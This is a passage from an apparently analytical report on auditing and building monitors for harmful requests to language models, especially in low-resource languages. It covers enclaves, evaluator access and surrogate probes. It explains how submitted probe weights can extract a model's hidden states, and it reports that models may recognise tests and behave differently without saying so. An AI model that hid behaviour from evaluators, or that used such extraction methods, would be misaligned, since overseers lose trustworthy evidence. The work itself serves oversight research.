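The outsider can't train the probe in advance, because the probe's weights have to fit hidden states that the outsider has never seen. Instead, the outsider would have to send labelled requests and training code to the provider, which would compute the hidden states, train the probe and report how well it did on requests held out from training. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal, called a flexible query API, that would make this practical. Auditors would get full access to mock versions of the model and data, develop their tests on those, and then submit them to run on the real versions. For a probe,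 a small open-weight model could serve as the mock.

Scores can still leak hidden states. If the provider accepts any weights, an outsider can submit a "classifier" whose first weight is 1 and whose other weights are all 0. Its score is then

w·h = h₁

which is the first entry of the hidden state. With 8,192 such classifiers, the outsider can read the whole vector. Returning a flag instead of a score only slows this down. By moving the threshold, the outsider can halve the range of possible values with each flag, so 16 flags are enough to pin down a 2-byte number and about 131,000 to recover the vector.

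A provider can prevent most of this by training the probe in-house on the outsider's examples and keeping the weights secret. It should also require a minimum number of examples, because a probe trained on one harmful and one harmless request mainly measures which of the two a new request resembles. Many such comparisons would show how the model arranges requests in its hidden states. Rounding the scores, limiting the number of probes, and releasing only summary figures, such as the AUROC for each language, would also help.

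*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a more general version of this arrangement. A standard interface would give evaluators signals from inside the model without revealing its parameters, and a controlled channel would limit how much information could leave. According to the proposal, the secure hardware is ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

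### Keeping the test secret as well

An auditor may want to hide its test prompts from the provider, because they lose much of their value if the provider trains on them, even by accident. Some are hard to replace. For example, native speakers have to write good Amharic prompts by hand. Sending the prompts through the provider's normal service reveals them.

Trask and colleagues tested a way to keep both the model and the prompts secret. They used a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. The procedure works as follows:

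1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software running on it. Each party compares this fingerprint with the one it expects.
3. The provider uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both over encrypted connections.
4. The enclave runs code only if both parties have approved it. Either party can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list that can't send data out.
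5. The evaluator receives summary results, and the enclave shuts down.

In the new pilot, researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way on part of AILuminate, a private safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute also used the method to test the model with its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, used only the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. The new pilot is an advance because both sides brought something they wanted to protect. Most of the researchers work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software, so their account is not independent.

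The pilot tested the model's answers, not a probe. But an enclave that holds the weights can compute hidden states, so it could in principle run an auditor's probe or the provider's on secret Amharic prompts and return the AUROC. Both parties would have to approve the code, and the provider would have to let an outsider's code read its model's hidden states, even if only the result leaves the enclave.

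The parties would still have to trust the chip's maker, which certifies the fingerprint and doesn't publish its lowest-level software. The fingerprint shows which software is running, but it doesn't prove that the provider uploaded the same model that it offers to customers. An auditor could compare the two models' answers, but this might not reveal small differences in the weights. A good test result also doesn't show whether the provider runs the probe on all its traffic, or at which threshold.

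Summary results don't show which requests a classifier got wrong. If the AUROC in Amharic is poor, an auditor would want to look at the misclassified requests, because some may be badly worded or wrongly labelled. That requires a score for every request, which leaks more about the model than a single summary figure does.

Auditors can instead work in a secure research environment on the provider's premises, where they can use its internal tools without taking the model away. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. On-site auditors can follow up a surprising result by trying another layer or reading individual errors, which is awkward through a fixed interface. They may also see trade secrets, but Casper and colleagues respond that employees may be the greater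 risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. However, they doubt that, without further legal rules, a company can hold auditors to confidentiality as effectively as its own staff.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that testing outputs can show that a failure exists but can't rule out others, because no one can try every input. White-box methods let auditors look for causes and make stronger claims about inputs they haven't tried. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors say what access they had, and that audits needing more scrutiny get more access. They note that many policies that call for audits don't specify a level of access.

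In one of their examples, an auditor uses a probe to test whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the hidden states whether a user had declared themselves conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. The example is weaker than it seems, because a failed probe shows only that this kind of classifier couldn't use the information, and the model's later layers might still be able to.

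*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the required minimum for audits and that overly broad access has risks, such as exposing trade secrets or helping people exploit the system. Black-box tests don't depend on how a model works inside, so an auditor can reuse a set of Amharic requests on next year's model, whereas a probe would need retraining. The paper adds that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

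Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests whether models work against their developers, disputes this last claim. Models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Apollo Research therefore argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, for example to alter the model's activations during a test.

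This objection is weaker against tests of a misuse classifier. A probe's score depends on the text and whatever precedes it, so the same request in the same context gets essentially the same score whether it comes from an auditor or a user. If the test requests resemble what users write and the auditor tests the same system that users get, black-box tests that return scores are enough to establish that a probe fails in Amharic. Casper and colleagues are right that finding out why it fails requires more access.

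*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide this access. It also notes a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what companies have put in place.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI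 safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

These exclusions may prevent METR from seeing in full the raw hidden states that probes read, because hidden states reveal the model's width, which is part of its architecture. Scores from Anthropic's classifiers would reveal much less. If Anthropic supplied those scores, METR could probably test the classifiers in different languages within the rules. But without customer data, it can't search real conversations for harmful requests that the classifiers missed.

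Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. Reuters describes three tiers, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly challenge.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they may receive "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems" and other material, depending on what each assessment needs. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, but access to one can range from sending it questions to reading its weights.

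Goodfire has the clearest permission to examine a proprietary model's internals. OpenAI announced that Goodfire's researchers will "analyze model internals" to monitor and debug training (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Still, the arrangement shows that OpenAI is willing to let outsiders read activations when it wants their help.

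The other three assessments depend less clearly on internals:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints and monitoring records. The two have also agreed in principle on a test of OpenAI's monitors, which would be a natural occasion to test any activation classifiers among them.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can send queries to checkpoints from the middle of training, but OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. A provider could give any of those reasons for refusing access to hidden states.
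- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A chain of thought is text, so reading it is no substitute for reading activations.

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' "very narrow scopes" and pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to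 deepen the relationships over time. Contact with staff matters because the engineers who maintain a probe are most likely to know whether anyone has tested it in a particular language, such as Amharic.

Performance across languages is not the stated subject of any of OpenAI's four assessments. The first phase focuses on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so it does not focus on classifiers that screen customers' requests. An assessor could still ask to test those classifiers. Transluce has committed to publishing what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, so a refusal would at least be public.

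Even if an evaluator tests a probe separately for each language, the public may not see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That report covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and those details could help competitors. A table of detection and false positive rates by language would help competitors little, so a company would find it harder to justify withholding one for that reason. The company might still argue that the table would show attackers which languages to use.

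## Monitoring a proprietary model without its activations

A hospital that uses a proprietary model through its provider's service still has the text of its users' requests and the model's answers. It can run an open-weight model on that text as a surrogate and train a probe on the surrogate's hidden states. Rakuten's filter for personal data works this way, running Llama-3.1-8B alongside the model that answers users. The hospital can also classify the text without reading any hidden states, or ask the proprietary model whether a conversation is harmful.

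### Two classifiers that could run on a surrogate

SIREN, the classifier that Jiao and colleagues built, combines hidden states from every layer of a model. Training it takes five steps:

1. Run labelled texts through the model and, at each layer, average the hidden states over all tokens.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
3. Keep the entries with the largest weights, adding entries until they make up a chosen share of the total weight, usually 60% to 90%.
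4. Multiply the kept entries by a factor that reflects how well their layer's probe performed.
5. Join the results into one long vector and train a small neural network on it.

The factor for a layer is

α = (F1 of this layer − lowest F1) / (highest F1 − lowest F1)

so the best layer counts fully and the worst not at all. Few entries carry most of the signal. On Llama-3.2-1B, a share of 90% kept only 4,214 of about 32,700 entries, and the classifier did as well as with all of them.

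SIREN's average F1 was between 85.6 and 86.7 on four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 70.7 to 83.4 for guard models built from the same bases. SIREN's scores are inflated because it was trained on the benchmarks' own training data. The Think benchmark is a fairer test because SIREN was not trained on any of its data. It consists of reasoning and answers that three models wrote in response to harmful prompts. SIREN also outperformed the guard models on Think, by an average of 11.2 F1 points in the 8-billion-parameter comparison.

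Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, use a simpler classifier, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. At each layer, they average the last token's vectors for harmful prompts and for harmless ones. These two averages are the prototypes. They also estimate a matrix Σ that describes how the vectors scatter around the averages. The distance from a new prompt's vector h to a prototype μ is

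d = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences relative to the scatter. A difference of 5 in one entry counts heavily if that entry's standard deviation is 1, and very little if it is 10. The method converts each layer's two distances into a probability of harm, then combines the layers in a weighted sum, with a penalty that removes the unhelpful ones.

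Because both classes share the same Σ, comparing the squared distances at one layer amounts to a linear probe with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

This is the harmfulness direction corrected for scatter. Mohammad and Bayazıt gained less than one point of F1 from such a correction, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues raised the average F1 from 77.2 to 86.3 on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the ordinary distance with the Mahalanobis distance. Adding the other layers raised it to 88.3.

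| Classifier | Average F1 on eight test sets |
|---|---|
| Prototype Moderator on OLMo2-7B | 90.2 |
| Prototype Moderator on Llama-3.1-8B | 88.3 |
| Prototype Moderator on Mistral-7B | 87.6 |
| Prototype Moderator on Qwen3-8B | 86.0 |
| WildGuard, the best guard model tested | 88.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.6 |
| Flagging everything (calculated) | 70.8 |

The classifier needs little training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an F1 of 82.7 with 100 examples and 86.2 with 1,000. It flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

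Most of the two teams' tests amount to tests of a surrogate, though neither team set out to test one. The classifiers read stored texts, many of them written by people or other models, and the labels don't depend on which model would answer. In another test, by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, the classifier read the activations of the model that was answering, Mistral-7B. Replacing that model's answers to flagged prompts with a refusal cut the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 78% to 16%, and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 6%. A hospital could do the same with flags from a surrogate, since blocking a request doesn't require access to the model that would answer it.

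OmniGuard's text results are also surrogate results. A hospital could run Llama-3.3-70B and OmniGuard alongside a proprietary assistant, but OmniGuard would classify the text using Llama's activations rather than the assistant's.

### What the surrogate costs

With a surrogate, the hospital loses the main advantage of a probe, because it has to run a whole model just to produce the hidden states. The ICML summary of *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* contrasts the method with adding a separate safety system, but a hospital that uses a surrogate does add one. Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured about 0.2 milliseconds for the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B and about 40 milliseconds for processing a 256-token prompt. A user would hardly notice 40 milliseconds, but the hospital needs hardware to run the surrogate.

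Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard is about 120 times as fast as the next fastest detector. That figure also assumes that the base model has already processed the request. If a 70-billion-parameter model has to be run separately as a surrogate, it needs about ten times as much computation per token as a 7-billion-parameter guard model, so the guard model would probably be faster.

Even a surrogate of the same size as the guard model saves less computation than Jiao and colleagues estimate. They estimate that the guard model needs four times as much computation as SIREN, because it generates a four-token verdict and their formula assigns the same amount of computation to each token. But a model has to process the whole input before it can generate the first token. With their input of 128 tokens, the guard model processes 131 tokens and the surrogate 128, a difference of about 2%. The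 difference in time may be larger, because the computer has to reload all the model's weights for each generated token.

The surrogate can be fairly small, at least for English. With the Prototype Moderator, Llama models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters reached average F1 scores of 84.8, 88.1, 88.3 and 90.5. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, mattered more than size. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 78.3. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound harmful, the untuned version scored 76.3, compared with 97.4 for the tuned one. This could be a problem for low-resource languages. A developer looking for an Amharic surrogate may find a model further trained on plain Amharic text, which may process the language well but not separate harmful requests from harmless ones very well.

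A hospital that already runs a guard model can use it as the surrogate. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the hidden states of guard models and raised the average F1 from 77.0 to 87.1 for Llama Guard 3 and from 83.4 to 87.6 for Qwen3Guard-4B. SIREN scored 86.3 and 86.7 on the general-purpose models that the guard models were built from, so the guard models' safety training added less than a point. Most of the gain probably comes from fitting a classifier to the benchmarks' labels.

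### When the surrogate understands less

A probe on the proprietary model and the model's answer both depend on how that model interprets the request. A probe on a surrogate model depends on the surrogate's interpretation instead, so the outcome for a harmful request depends on both models.

| Proprietary model | Surrogate | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the language | Understands it | The probe can work about as well as it does in tests |
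| Understands the language | Does not understand it | The user gets a useful answer, and the probe may miss the request |
| Does not understand the language | Understands it | The probe flags a request that would have got a poor answer anyway |
| Does not understand the language | Does not understand it | The probe may miss the request, but the answer is probably poor |

Pairing a capable model with a surrogate that can't understand the language is dangerous, and it is likely to happen in low-resource languages. Proprietary models are typically much larger than the surrogates a hospital can afford to run. The 7- to 9-billion-parameter models in Aziz and colleagues' study answered multiple-choice questions in four low-resource languages only slightly better than chance, if at all. Scores from a surrogate that doesn't understand a request are also unreliable for harmless requests, so the hospital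 may get false alarms as well as misses.

The hospital can check for this mismatch without writing harmful prompts by giving both models the same comprehension questions in Amharic. If the proprietary model does far better, the hospital shouldn't rely on the surrogate in that language. Even if the scores are equal, the hospital still needs to test the probe on labelled harmful and harmless requests. A probe on the surrogate has an advantage over the provider's own, since the hospital can train it on Amharic examples, try every layer and set a separate threshold for the language.

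The best indication of how well a surrogate model would work comes from Aziz and colleagues' few-shot classifier, which caught far more harmful prompts in low-resource languages on Gemma than on Llama. The hospital could use Gemma as its surrogate, but the tests don't show how a classifier built on it would treat a nurse's question about an overdose.

Using several surrogates could help if they fail in different languages. In English, the gains from combining models are modest. Jiao and colleagues combined SIREN's outputs on different base models and reached an F1 of at most 87.7, one point above the best single model, and some pairs did worse than their better member. In their table, the four pairs from different model families average 86.1 and the two same-family pairs 86.4, although they write that mixed pairs tend to do better. A stronger reason to mix families, which these English averages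 can't measure, is that one may handle a language that another doesn't, as Ermellino and colleagues found with Llama and Qwen in Czech.

A surrogate also works from incomplete input. It lacks any instructions the provider adds on its servers, any web pages the proprietary model retrieves there, and often the reasoning the model produces before its answer. The missing reasoning may matter least. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues read hidden states at the end of a model's reasoning instead of at the end of the prompt, F1 rose by at most half a point, and on smaller models it fell.

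A surrogate model can read a proprietary model's answer and check it as it arrives. Jiao and colleagues used SIREN to score reasoning texts token by token, averaging the hidden states up to each token. It caught more harmful texts than a guard model built for the purpose. They measured only how many harmful texts it caught, so the false positive rate in this setting is unknown.

### Mapping one model's hidden states to another's

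Hidden states from two models are not directly comparable, but a developer can fit a map between them. Let hₛ be the surrogate's hidden state for a text and hₚ the proprietary model's. A linear map A that predicts one from the other minimizes

Σ ‖hₚ − A hₛ‖²

over a sample of texts. No harm labels are necessary, but the developer needs hₚ for every text in the sample, and only the provider has it.

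Suppose the provider supplied that sample once, together with the weights w of its own probe. The hospital could then estimate the proprietary model's hidden states from the surrogate's and compute

w·(A hₛ) = (Aᵀw)·hₛ

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the surrogate's hidden state, so it is just another linear probe on the surrogate. It can't separate harmful from harmless requests any better than the best linear probe the hospital could have trained there directly. A map can save labelling work, but it can't make up for a surrogate that handles Amharic poorly.

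A map in the other direction would transfer a probe from an open-weight model to the proprietary one. Running that probe would require reading the proprietary model's hidden states for every request, so only the provider could use it.

The successful transfers involve models whose activations the researcher can read. Duan's label-free repair realigned an updated model's activations with those of the old version, so it needed access to both. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* concerns closely related models, and applying a probe to the distilled model still requires reading its hidden states. If a company has built its proprietary model on an open-weight one, the open-weight model is a natural surrogate for outsiders to use, because the two probably understand much the same languages.

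### Guard models and translation

A guard model needs only text, but good results in English are weak evidence that it will work in other languages. WildGuard was the best guard model in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' tests. Verma and colleagues tested it and other guard models on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and on Thai and Ukrainian texts, some of them harmless.

| Guard model | MultiJail | Thai tweets | Ukrainian toxicity |
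|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.9% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| WildGuard | 42.6% | 40.4% | 55.0% |
| AegisGuard, stricter setting | 79.7% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| PolyGuard | 82.0% | 70.5% | 76.1% |
| Flagging nothing (estimate) | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Flagging everything (estimate) | 100% | 61% | 50% |

WildGuard missed more than half of the MultiJail prompts. It must have flagged very little in Thai, because its accuracy there is close to that of a classifier that flags nothing. PolyGuard did best overall, with an average of 82% over ten languages, but it may do worse in Amharic or Yoruba.

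The hospital could instead translate each request into English and use a classifier that works well in English. Errors at the two steps add up. If the translation preserves the harmful meaning in 90% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches 81%. Translation can also make a harmless request sound harmful, for example by choosing the wrong sense of "blow up". Translation tends to be weakest for the languages where the hospital most needs it, since Amharic had by far the worst translations in Balani and Panda's check. Sending patients' messages to an outside translation service also raises a privacy problem, although the hospital can run an open translation model itself.

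The proprietary model could also translate each request into English itself, and a guard model would classify the translation. If the model understands a harmful request well enough to give useful help, its translation should usually include the harmful part, so this avoids the danger of pairing a capable model with a weak surrogate. The translation could still soften a request or leave something out, and the model might refuse to translate. The hospital could treat a refusal as a warning, but not in a language where the model also refuses many harmless requests, as Qwen did in Yoruba. Native speakers would have to compare a sample of translations with the originals before anyone relied on them.

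### Token probabilities as a score

A guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" leaves no threshold to adjust. Jiao and colleagues count this as an advantage of SIREN, whose scores are continuous. But whoever runs an open guard model can read the probabilities it assigns to the two words and compute

score = log P("unsafe") − log P("safe")

This makes it possible to correct a shift like the one in language A. Suppose a guard model assigns "unsafe" a probability of about 30% on harmful Amharic requests and 2% on harmless ones. It would label nearly everything safe, but a threshold of 10% would separate the two groups.

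The same approach works on a proprietary model if the service returns token probabilities. The customer asks for a one-word verdict and reads the probabilities of the possible answers. If the service returns only text, the customer can ask the same question several times and count the verdicts. Asking twenty times gives a score in steps of 5% and costs up to twenty times as much. Neither method helps if the model's verdict probabilities are the same for harmful and harmless requests.

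### Asking the model itself

Anthropic has used a method of this kind, which it calls self-assessment, on a large part of Claude's traffic since June 2026, according to Business Today. After Claude answers, it receives a hidden instruction to judge the conversation and writes a short verdict, which can include the type of harm, the priority and whether Claude refused the request. The user doesn't see the verdict, and it doesn't block anything. It is used to select conversations for later review.

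A verdict takes about 10 extra tokens and adds less than 2% to the computation, the Indian news site ABP Live reports. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, explains that the added computation is small because Claude has already processed the conversation and doesn't have to start again. Self-assessment saves computation in the same way as a probe, but without a separate classifier that reads activations. Anthropic's probe-based system adds slightly less computation, about 1%.

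On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment reportedly finds 78% of harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Business Today, which words this more carefully than the other two outlets, gives the 78% as a share of the potentially harmful conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier had flagged. If that classifier finds 80 of every 100 harmful conversations and makes no false flags, self-assessment finds about 62 of those 80 and anywhere from none to all of the other 20, so its true detection rate could be between 62% and 82%. False flags by the classifier would also change the calculation, because self-assessment would be right to ignore them.

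A 1% false positive rate is workable when flagged conversations are reviewed later. If harmful conversations are as rare as in the opening example, about 1 flag in 14 will be correct. Reviewers can start with the flags marked as high priority and can also look for customers with many flags. In August, according to ABP Live, the system flagged more than 100,000 cases of child sexual abuse material linked to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities.

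Self-assessment also depends on the model's comprehension. Prothom Alo describes it as drawing on Claude's own knowledge and analysis, so detection may improve as the model does. It may also get worse in languages Claude handles less well, and the reported figures aren't broken down by language. Using Claude as its own monitor avoids the risk that a surrogate is less capable than the model it monitors. But a model may understand enough to help with a request and still misjudge the conversation. Asking a model directly can also be a poor way to find out what it represents, as Goodfire found when it prompted Llama to find personal data.

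A customer can imitate self-assessment with only black-box access, by sending each conversation back to the model and asking for a verdict. This version will probably be less accurate, because Anthropic evidently trained Claude for the task, since ABP Live reports that Anthropic's system still found up to 90% of threats such as fraud and cyberattacks when the training data contained no examples of them. The customer may also have to pay for the whole conversation twice. A hospital that wants to block harmful answers would have to hold each one until the verdict arrives, whereas Anthropic leaves immediate blocking to other safeguards. Business Today reports that Anthropic's system may miss harmful activity when users try to evade it.

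False alarms in one language could also affect a whole organization. If self-assessment flags 1% of harmless conversations in English but 10% in Amharic, a hospital whose patients mostly write in Amharic will have nearly ten times the usual flag rate. The hospital will look like an abuser to a reviewer who is looking for customers with many flags.
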